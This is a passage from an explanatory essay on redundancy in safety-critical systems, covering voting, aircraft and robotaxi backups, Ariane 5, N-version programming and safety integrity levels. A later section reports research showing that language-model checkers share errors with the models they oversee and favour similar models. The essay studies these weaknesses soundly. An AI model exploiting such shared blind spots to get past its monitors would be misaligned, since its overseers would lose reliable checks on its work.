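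In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes err. One of his methods was to use three copies of each part and pass their outputs through a "majority organ".

To see how much this helps, suppose each channel gives the right answer with probability R, and that one channel's failure has no effect on the others. The vote succeeds in two cases:

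- All three channels are right, which has probability R × R × R = R³.
- Exactly two are right. For any particular pair, this has probability R²(1 − R). There are three possible pairs, so the total is 3R²(1 − R).

Adding the two cases gives R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³. If each channel fails 1% of the time, R is 0.99 and the formula gives 0.9997. The vote therefore fails about 0.03% of the time, roughly 1/34 as often as a single channel.

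| One channel fails | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

Voting lowers reliability when R, the reliability of a single channel, is below 0.5. The difference between the vote's reliability and a single channel's is R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative in that range. If each channel is usually wrong, a majority of them is even more likely to be wrong.

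A channel that is usually right can still be wrong more often than right in particular circumstances. Software that recognises pedestrians correctly 99% of the time might fail on most people pushing a bicycle across a dark road. In that situation, voting among such channels makes the wrong answer more likely.

Age has a similar effect. If channels fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, three voting channels last on average only five-sixths as long as one, because the arrangement fails as soon as a second channel does. Voting is far better over a short period. If a channel fails after 10,000 hours on average, the chance of losing it on a ten-hour flight is about one in 1,000, while the chance of losing two out of three is about three in a million. Mechanics have to replace a failed channel before the next flight to keep that advantage.

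The voter can fail too. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the whole system fails about 0.13% of the time instead of 0.03%, and most of those failures come from the voter. Von Neumann allowed for this and found that his triplicated scheme could keep errors under control only if the voter erred less than one time in six. Designers therefore keep voters very simple or triplicate them as well.

Voting also works only when a question has one right answer. Two driving programs, both working correctly, might plan to pass a stopped lorry on different sides, and averaging their steering would send the car into the back of it. Voting therefore suits sensor readings and fixed calculations better than open-ended decisions.

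### Computers built differently

The 0.03% figure assumes that the channels fail independently, but identical computers running identical software will all fail at the same moment from the same programming error. The usual protection is to build the channels differently, which is called diversity.

Fly-by-wire airliners are the best-known example of machine redundancy. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Dominique Brière and Pascal Traverse described the Airbus A320's system in a 1993 paper. Two types of computer can control the aircraft's pitch. They come from different manufacturers, and one type uses a Motorola processor while the other uses an Intel processor.

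Each computer also has two halves. One calculates the command for the control surface, and the other repeats the calculation with different software. If the results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Airbus needed four separate software packages because there are two types of computer, each with two programs. If every computer failed, the pilots could still use mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane to keep the aircraft stable while they tried to restart the computers.

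Each of these computers checks itself by comparing its two halves and withdraws if it finds a fault, without a vote among the computers. This helps the rest of the system, because a silent computer is easier to replace than one that keeps sending wrong commands. The threshold for disagreement is hard to set because the two halves read their sensors at slightly different moments and never agree exactly. It has to be loose enough to keep healthy computers connected but tight enough to stop a wrong command.

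As the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh explained in a 1996 paper, the company's 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors from different makers. All nine processors run the same program, which Boeing translated into machine code with three different compilers. This protects against a flaw in one type of processor or in one compiler, but not against a mistake in the program itself.

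### A simple monitor that can take over

Diversity is expensive when the system is complicated, because engineers have to build the complicated part more than once. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed an alternative in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A monitor decides which of them is in charge:

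1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what state the system would be in by the next check.
3. It calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from that state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a car is heading towards a stationary obstacle at 130 kilometres an hour, and its simple controller can only brake firmly. Stopping takes 93 metres. If checking and applying the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 11 metres first. The monitor therefore has to intervene when the obstacle is 104 metres away. Until then, it can allow any command from the complex controller.

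This monitor checks only the movement that results from the complex controller's decision, not the reason for the decision or whether a better one existed. That makes the design attractive for AI, whose reasoning is often hard to inspect. Some newer driving systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. In an October 2026 paper, which the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan warned UN regulators that people can see little of how such models reach decisions and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Checking only the movement avoids part of this problem.

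Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced control software has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older and well-understood 747. Engineers now call this kind of design "run-time assurance": a trusted monitor checks a less trusted controller during operation.

The method works only if engineers can define the danger as a boundary, sensors can accurately measure how close the system is to that boundary, and a backup action works from anywhere inside it. These conditions are often met when preventing a collision with a fixed object, but not when protecting a user's files from a coding agent, because no formula separates a harmful deletion from a useful one. The classifier that checks Claude Code's actions is also a monitor, but it has to judge each command and is sometimes wrong.

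### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. An alarm can help a distracted pilot, but in a hard turn, blood can drain from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout, which leaves the pilot unable to respond.

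In this case the complex controller is the pilot. The system tracks the aircraft's position and repeatedly predicts the path it would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Only when the path is about to reach a safety margin above the ground does the system perform the manoeuvre, and it then returns control to the pilot.

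The altitude at which the system must start a pull-up depends on the aircraft's speed and dive angle. An F-16 diving at 50 degrees and 300 metres a second drops about 780 metres during a 5-g pull-up, and each second of delay beforehand adds another 230 metres. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be too high for gentle flying or too low for a steep dive.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying from Arizona blacked out in a turn of about 8 g. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet, passing the speed of sound, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system began a pull-up below 9,000 feet, and the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents.

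Those figures don't include unnecessary pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent. But the Arizona case is strong evidence that the system can work without a person, because the pilot was unconscious when it took over.

The designers' priorities for the system were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. They ranked preventing collisions last because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them for no reason. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and pilots can still override it.

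Uber's one-second braking delay was also meant to limit false alarms, but it began after the software had recognised an emergency. The F-16 system waits only as long as its own manoeuvre can still succeed. The Volvo emergency braking that Uber disabled would have been roughly this kind of monitor.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

A monitor needs a safe action to switch to. For many machines that action is to stop, and a system that stops safely after a fault is called fail-safe. In many lifts, for example, electricity holds the brake open, so a power cut makes it clamp shut. Boeing's redesign of MCAS follows the same principle. The software now compares two sensors, and if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, it turns itself off for the rest of the flight. It does not have to determine which sensor is right, because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

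A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. The A320's flight controls have to do this, because an airliner cannot stop in mid-air.

A fail-safe system is not enough for a car, even though a car can stop almost anywhere, because the car must still be driven while it slows down from high speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 130 kilometres an hour in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. If its steering fails with the wheels pointing straight ahead at the start of a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car crosses the lane marking after about 42 metres, or 1.2 seconds. That is less than half the time the average driver needs to take over.

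A controlled stop at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. During that time the car has to steer, brake and detect what is ahead, so it needs to be fail-operational until it reaches a place where it can be fail-safe. The backup can be simpler than the main system because the car doesn't have to finish the journey.

### What Waymo duplicates

Waymo's published safety report, which it last revised in 2021, shows how a company can build a car this way.

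| Function | Backup |
|---|---|
| Computing | A second computer runs all the time and stops the car if it detects that the main one has failed |
| Braking | A second complete braking system; either can stop the car |
| Steering | A second motor, with its own controller and power supply |
| Power | Independent sources for the critical driving systems |
| Collision avoidance | Separate systems that slow or stop the car if the main one misses an object |
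| Positioning | Two sets of motion sensors that check each other |

Waymo's design combines several methods. Braking and steering each have a second channel that can do the same job. The second computer is closer to Sha's simple controller, because its task is to stop the car, not complete the trip. The separate collision-avoidance systems are monitors. The car also uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors have different weaknesses, so darkness can hamper a camera without affecting the other two.

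Separate power supplies matter because two steering motors on one circuit would both stop if that circuit failed. The report describes what Waymo protects against, but it gives no failure rates for any of these parts, so it doesn't show how well the protections work.

Waymo's remote workers, whom it calls "fleet response", advise its cars but do not steer or brake them, so they could not rescue a car whose brakes had failed. A car in a confusing situation can send them a question, such as whether a lane is closed. They can look through its cameras and answer or suggest a path. Waymo says the car's own software stays in control and does not rely solely on their advice.

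NTC's *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, calls this kind of work remote assistance, in which the automated system still does all the driving. Regulators are still sorting out the terms. A UK paper from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

- **Remote termination** disables the automated driving feature until someone lifts the restriction.
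- **Remote fleet management** means observing the vehicles without driving them.
- **Remote assistance** gives the system information while it continues to drive.
- **Remote driving** puts a person elsewhere in control of the vehicle.

During the San Francisco blackout, the cars were waiting for answers from people. Duplicate hardware would not have helped, because a second computer with the same instructions would also have waited.

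### The UN driving regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate treaty that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

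Neither vote changed national law immediately. In a treaty notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called No. 185 a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Each country decides how much of the global regulation to write into its own rules, as the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains.

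The rules cover ordinary driving, critical situations such as an imminent collision, and system failures. They do not specify how many computers or braking systems a vehicle must have. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment from the UN commission that hosts the forum, would require manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy, diversity or the removal of automated functions. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

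This flexibility makes sense when designs vary so much, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The central requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that the draft included no way to measure this. Consumer Reports (2026), which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also asked for objective criteria.

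The regulations separate automated driving features by whether they rely on a person. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, from a vehicle-security company, describes the two classes:

- **ADSF-1** features rely on a fallback user, who has to resume driving when the system asks. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over control.
- **ADSF-2** features work without a fallback user, as in a robotaxi.

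If an ADSF-1 vehicle has no available user, or the user does not respond, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This makes the person an optional layer of protection and the automatic stop the last one. That order is sensible because many drivers respond late or not at all. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

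An older term, "minimal risk condition", comes from the engineering body SAE. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces SAE's definition of it as the condition to which a user or system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it.

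The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. Some of these outcomes are much safer than others, and reaching a parking space requires much more working equipment than stopping in the lane. The manufacturer's choice of stopping place therefore affects how capable the backup must be.

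SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that when a vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, both classes must aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules. But according to an April note published by UNECE, the expert group had not fully explored how the two classes would differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition. The experts recommended leaving the explanation out until the next phase of work.

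Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But according to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the regulation did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, because it did not define what an unsafe place was. A robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire station could therefore count as a success. Without these reports, regulators will find it hard to learn whether stopping is as safe as the design assumes.

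Work on amendments has already started. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a vehicle go straight to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains to hand over to the user. They also want to let the system take back full control if the user is not driving safely after a handover begins. The UK's paper on remote support suggests new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote help does not arrive.

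## Why backup systems fail together

A second steering motor protects a car only if it still works when the first one fails. Redundancy calculations often assume that it will, because they treat each channel's failures as independent. This assumption is reasonable for random faults, such as a worn bearing or a cracked solder joint, which seldom occur in two units at once, but it is wrong for design faults, which every copy has from the start. When one shared cause makes several channels fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

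### Ariane 5, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer while the other ran in parallel, ready to take over.

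The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when Ariane 5 no longer needed it. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence, a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert.

The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

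Neither unit on Ariane 5 had anything physically wrong with it. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any error, which is sensible if the error comes from a random hardware fault and a working backup is available. The A320's computers disconnect themselves for a similar reason, but Airbus gave them different software. Ariane 5's backup had the same flaw as the main unit and was processing data from the same flight, so a third identical unit would have shut down too.

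The board criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" in Ariane 5's development. It wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Its recommendations included switching off functions that a flight no longer needs and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the flaw. Nobody ran one, partly because the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory.

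### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy for flaws shared between copies is to have separate teams each write their own version of the software. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. It achieves the calculated reliability only if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs. They then compared the answers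 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

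Some programs failed on many of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Another program failed only 71 times, but two others also failed on all 71 of those inputs. A vote among these three would have been wrong at least as often as the best of them alone.

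Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Part of the task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Two programs with this mistake used different algorithms, so it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

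A fair objection to the study is that most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming that the programs fail independently, and they warned that one small task might not represent others.

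### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programmers can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to be hard for everyone (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*).

Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers working separately both fail on that input with probability d × d. Averaging over all inputs gives:

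Chance that both fail = (average d)² + variance of d

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs chosen at random will on average fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would give.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and two programs each have an independent one-in-five chance of failing on any of the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.2% of all inputs. Both fail on one in 25 of the hard inputs, which is 0.04% of all inputs. That is a hundred times the 0.0004% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates, because both programs fail only on the same hard inputs.

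That is still only a fifth of one program's failure rate, so the second program is worth having. Eckhardt and Lee reached a similar conclusion using an example in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 uses. Five programs that vote would fail about a hundredth as often, but if their failures were independent, they would fail less than a hundred-thousandth as often. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. They also showed that as more programs are added, the failure rate settles near the share of inputs on which most programmers go wrong. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

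AI has made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

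Programs written in different languages still often failed together. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. Asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

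Ron and colleagues nevertheless argue that diversity is useful. When they formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore protects well against accidentally choosing one bad program. It is much weaker against a common misunderstanding, because a group cannot outvote a mistake that most of its members share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

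### The beta factor

Engineers often summarise this problem with the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channels.

Suppose each channel fails 1% of the time and beta is 10%. The 1% then divides into 0.1% from shared causes and 0.9% from the channel's own faults. Two channels fail together if a shared cause strikes, or if both happen to fail separately:

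0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.108%

| Number of channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a beta of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The second channel is valuable with or without shared causes, although they make a joint failure about 11 times as likely as independence predicts. The third channel adds almost nothing when causes are shared, because it only reduces the chance of independent failures coinciding, which was already tiny. Halving beta to 5% would help far more, cutting the chance that two channels fail together to about 0.06%. Shared causes also make voting less reliable. A two-out-of-three vote among these channels would fail about 0.12% of the time, rather than the 0.03% that independence predicts.

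To reduce beta, engineers have to find out what the channels share. Software is one possibility, but a 2006 talk published by the NASA Office of Logic Design covers common-cause failures that come from manufacturing, testing, handling, documentation and the environment. For example, two computers from different makers can still both fail because they overheat in the same cabinet or because of the same error in a maintenance manual.

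The beta factor is a rough tool because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about 71% of the joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so adding more versions could have helped more than a simple beta calculation suggests. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation figure could describe failures whose probability changes from input to input.

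Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. A designer who multiplies two small failure probabilities to get a much smaller one is therefore relying on an assumption that testing cannot confirm.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

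Two language models have more in common than two programmers do. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and sometimes build one model from another. This matters when one model checks another's work, because the checker is useful only if it catches the first model's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

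| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer might have paired them for diversity without realizing that they offered almost none.

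*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The paper's measure corrects for this and also uses the probability each model gave to every possible answer. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means perfect agreement.

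In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a model from Meta. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. This correlation does not prove that similarity caused the generous marks, but it is plausible that a judge is less likely to reject a wrong answer it would have given itself.

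Research from 2026 suggests that simply adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

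9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more judges with this correlation could never raise the result above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models. That comparison probably overstates people's independence, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so people could not all be wrong together. But the models were just as correlated on a different task with fixed correct answers, so ambiguous sentences do not fully explain the correlation.

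Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can lead to an underestimate of how often a whole group does. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total. Chen's statistical model, which accounted for the correlation between pairs, predicted about 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, but no method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct one for any of those 17.

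People often recommend choosing the checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged the same true and false claims. The researchers used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With the first method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9% of the time) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With the second method, this rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

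Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows why the benefit was so small. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Share each checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |

In these invented examples, halving each checker's error rate helps more than switching model families, even if the correlation between the checkers' errors rises to 0.60. So although better models tend to make more similar mistakes, a designer should not choose a much weaker checker just because it comes from a different company.

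### What makes a backup different

A backup adds the most protection when it uses different information or a different method than the main system. For sensors, this means choosing types with different physical weaknesses, as Waymo does with cameras, radar and lidar. Their location matters too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

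Adding different sensors does not help if the fault is in the program that interprets their data. The Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg, but its software did not recognize that she was crossing the road, so another sensor connected to the same software would probably have made little difference. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, used a separate radar and program.

Physical limits do not depend on interpretation. A robot arm with a weak enough motor cannot injure anyone, even if every program controlling it has the same bug. Likewise, a coding agent without the password to a company's live database cannot delete the database, no matter how many models approve the command. But such limits also block useful work, so they suit actions the machine rarely needs to take.

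Rule-based checks, such as the automatic limit on shareholdings that Knight Capital lacked, are less restrictive. But if such a check takes its figures from the same faulty record as the trading program, it will be wrong at the same time. Designers should therefore give the check its own data source where possible.

A logical rule can reveal some errors by language models without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. When the models answered in text and the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch the error if both models also reject the true claim, because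 their answers are then consistent.

Backup systems can also fail together because they share a specification. If it contains a mistake, separate teams will build the same mistake into their programs. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguous requirement about angles. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that tackled this problem by writing two independent specifications and checking them against each other before programming began. That takes more work than asking several AI models to implement one document, but it addresses errors in the specification, which adding more implementations would not remove.

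A person can provide diversity too, especially with information the machines lack. A doctor who examines the patient has new evidence, and a colleague who knows that a folder contains the only copy of a project can recognise that a routine-looking deletion is dangerous. Someone who reads only the AI's summary has much less to add. People may also struggle with the same cases the machine gets wrong, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

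## How designers decide how much redundancy to add

Every backup costs money and needs maintenance, and because backups share causes of failure, each extra one usually prevents less harm than the one before. Designers therefore need a way to tell when a system has enough. Safety engineers usually start from the harm and work backwards to the equipment:

1. They name the harm as a specific event, such as petrol overflowing from a storage tank and exploding.
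2. They rate how severe it would be.
3. They decide how rare it has to be.
4. They estimate how often the danger will arise and give credit for the safeguards already in place, including any human response.
5. They design machines to supply whatever protection is still missing.

The human response enters this calculation as an assumption. If the assumption is too optimistic, the machines will be too weak.

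### Setting a target

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England, and the vapour exploded. British regulators and companies later applied these steps to similar tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under this guidance, the risk from a single scenario is "broadly acceptable" if the scenario would kill one person less than once in 100,000 years, two to ten people less than once in a million years, or 11 to 50 people less than once in 10 million years. A company may run a higher risk, within limits, only if it has reduced that risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

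Engineers then turn the target into a requirement for the equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 grades electronic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only when needed, such as closing a valve, the level depends on its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The table combines figures from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* and the instrument maker PR electronics.

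| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures, if the function runs continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
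| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion hours |

To qualify for a safety level, a system must have a low enough failure rate. Its developers must also follow design and checking procedures that get stricter as the level rises, because failure-rate calculations based on parts wearing out do not cover software mistakes.

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving gets level B if at least 99% of drivers could control it and level D if fewer than 90% could. For random hardware faults, level D allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and level B less than one in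 10 million. A robotaxi has no driver to control the fault, so the same fault will often need a higher level than in an ordinary car.

Aviation sets its targets per flight hour, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains. The FAA is the US aviation regulator.

| Rating | Typical effect of the failure | Highest average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours |
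| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Crew may be too overloaded to cope; a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures combined. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit.

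No test could confirm a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. The FAA also requires that no single fault, however unlikely it seems, can cause a catastrophic failure, and it counts any group of faults that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single fault. This rule forces designers to add redundancy where the consequences are worst, but it applies only after somebody has rated the failure as catastrophic.

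### Credit for a human response

Chemical plants and fuel depots often use layers of protection analysis. Engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, will fail to stop it.

Suppose a tank would overflow once a year if nothing intervened, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. An alarm tells an operator to stop the pump, and the engineers assume that the operator fails 10% of the time. An automatic shut-off is the only other safeguard:

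1 overflow a year × 1/10 × chance that the shut-off fails = 1/10,000 a year

If designers take credit for the operator, the shut-off is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. Without that credit, the limit is once in 10,000. These limits are at the strictest ends of safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 and 3, so counting the operator lowers the required level by one. The company can then avoid a second valve, another sensor and years of extra testing, which gives it a strong incentive to claim the credit.

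The fuel storage guidance therefore restricts the claim. If the alarm comes through the plant's ordinary control system, the operator's response can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. Several other conditions apply:

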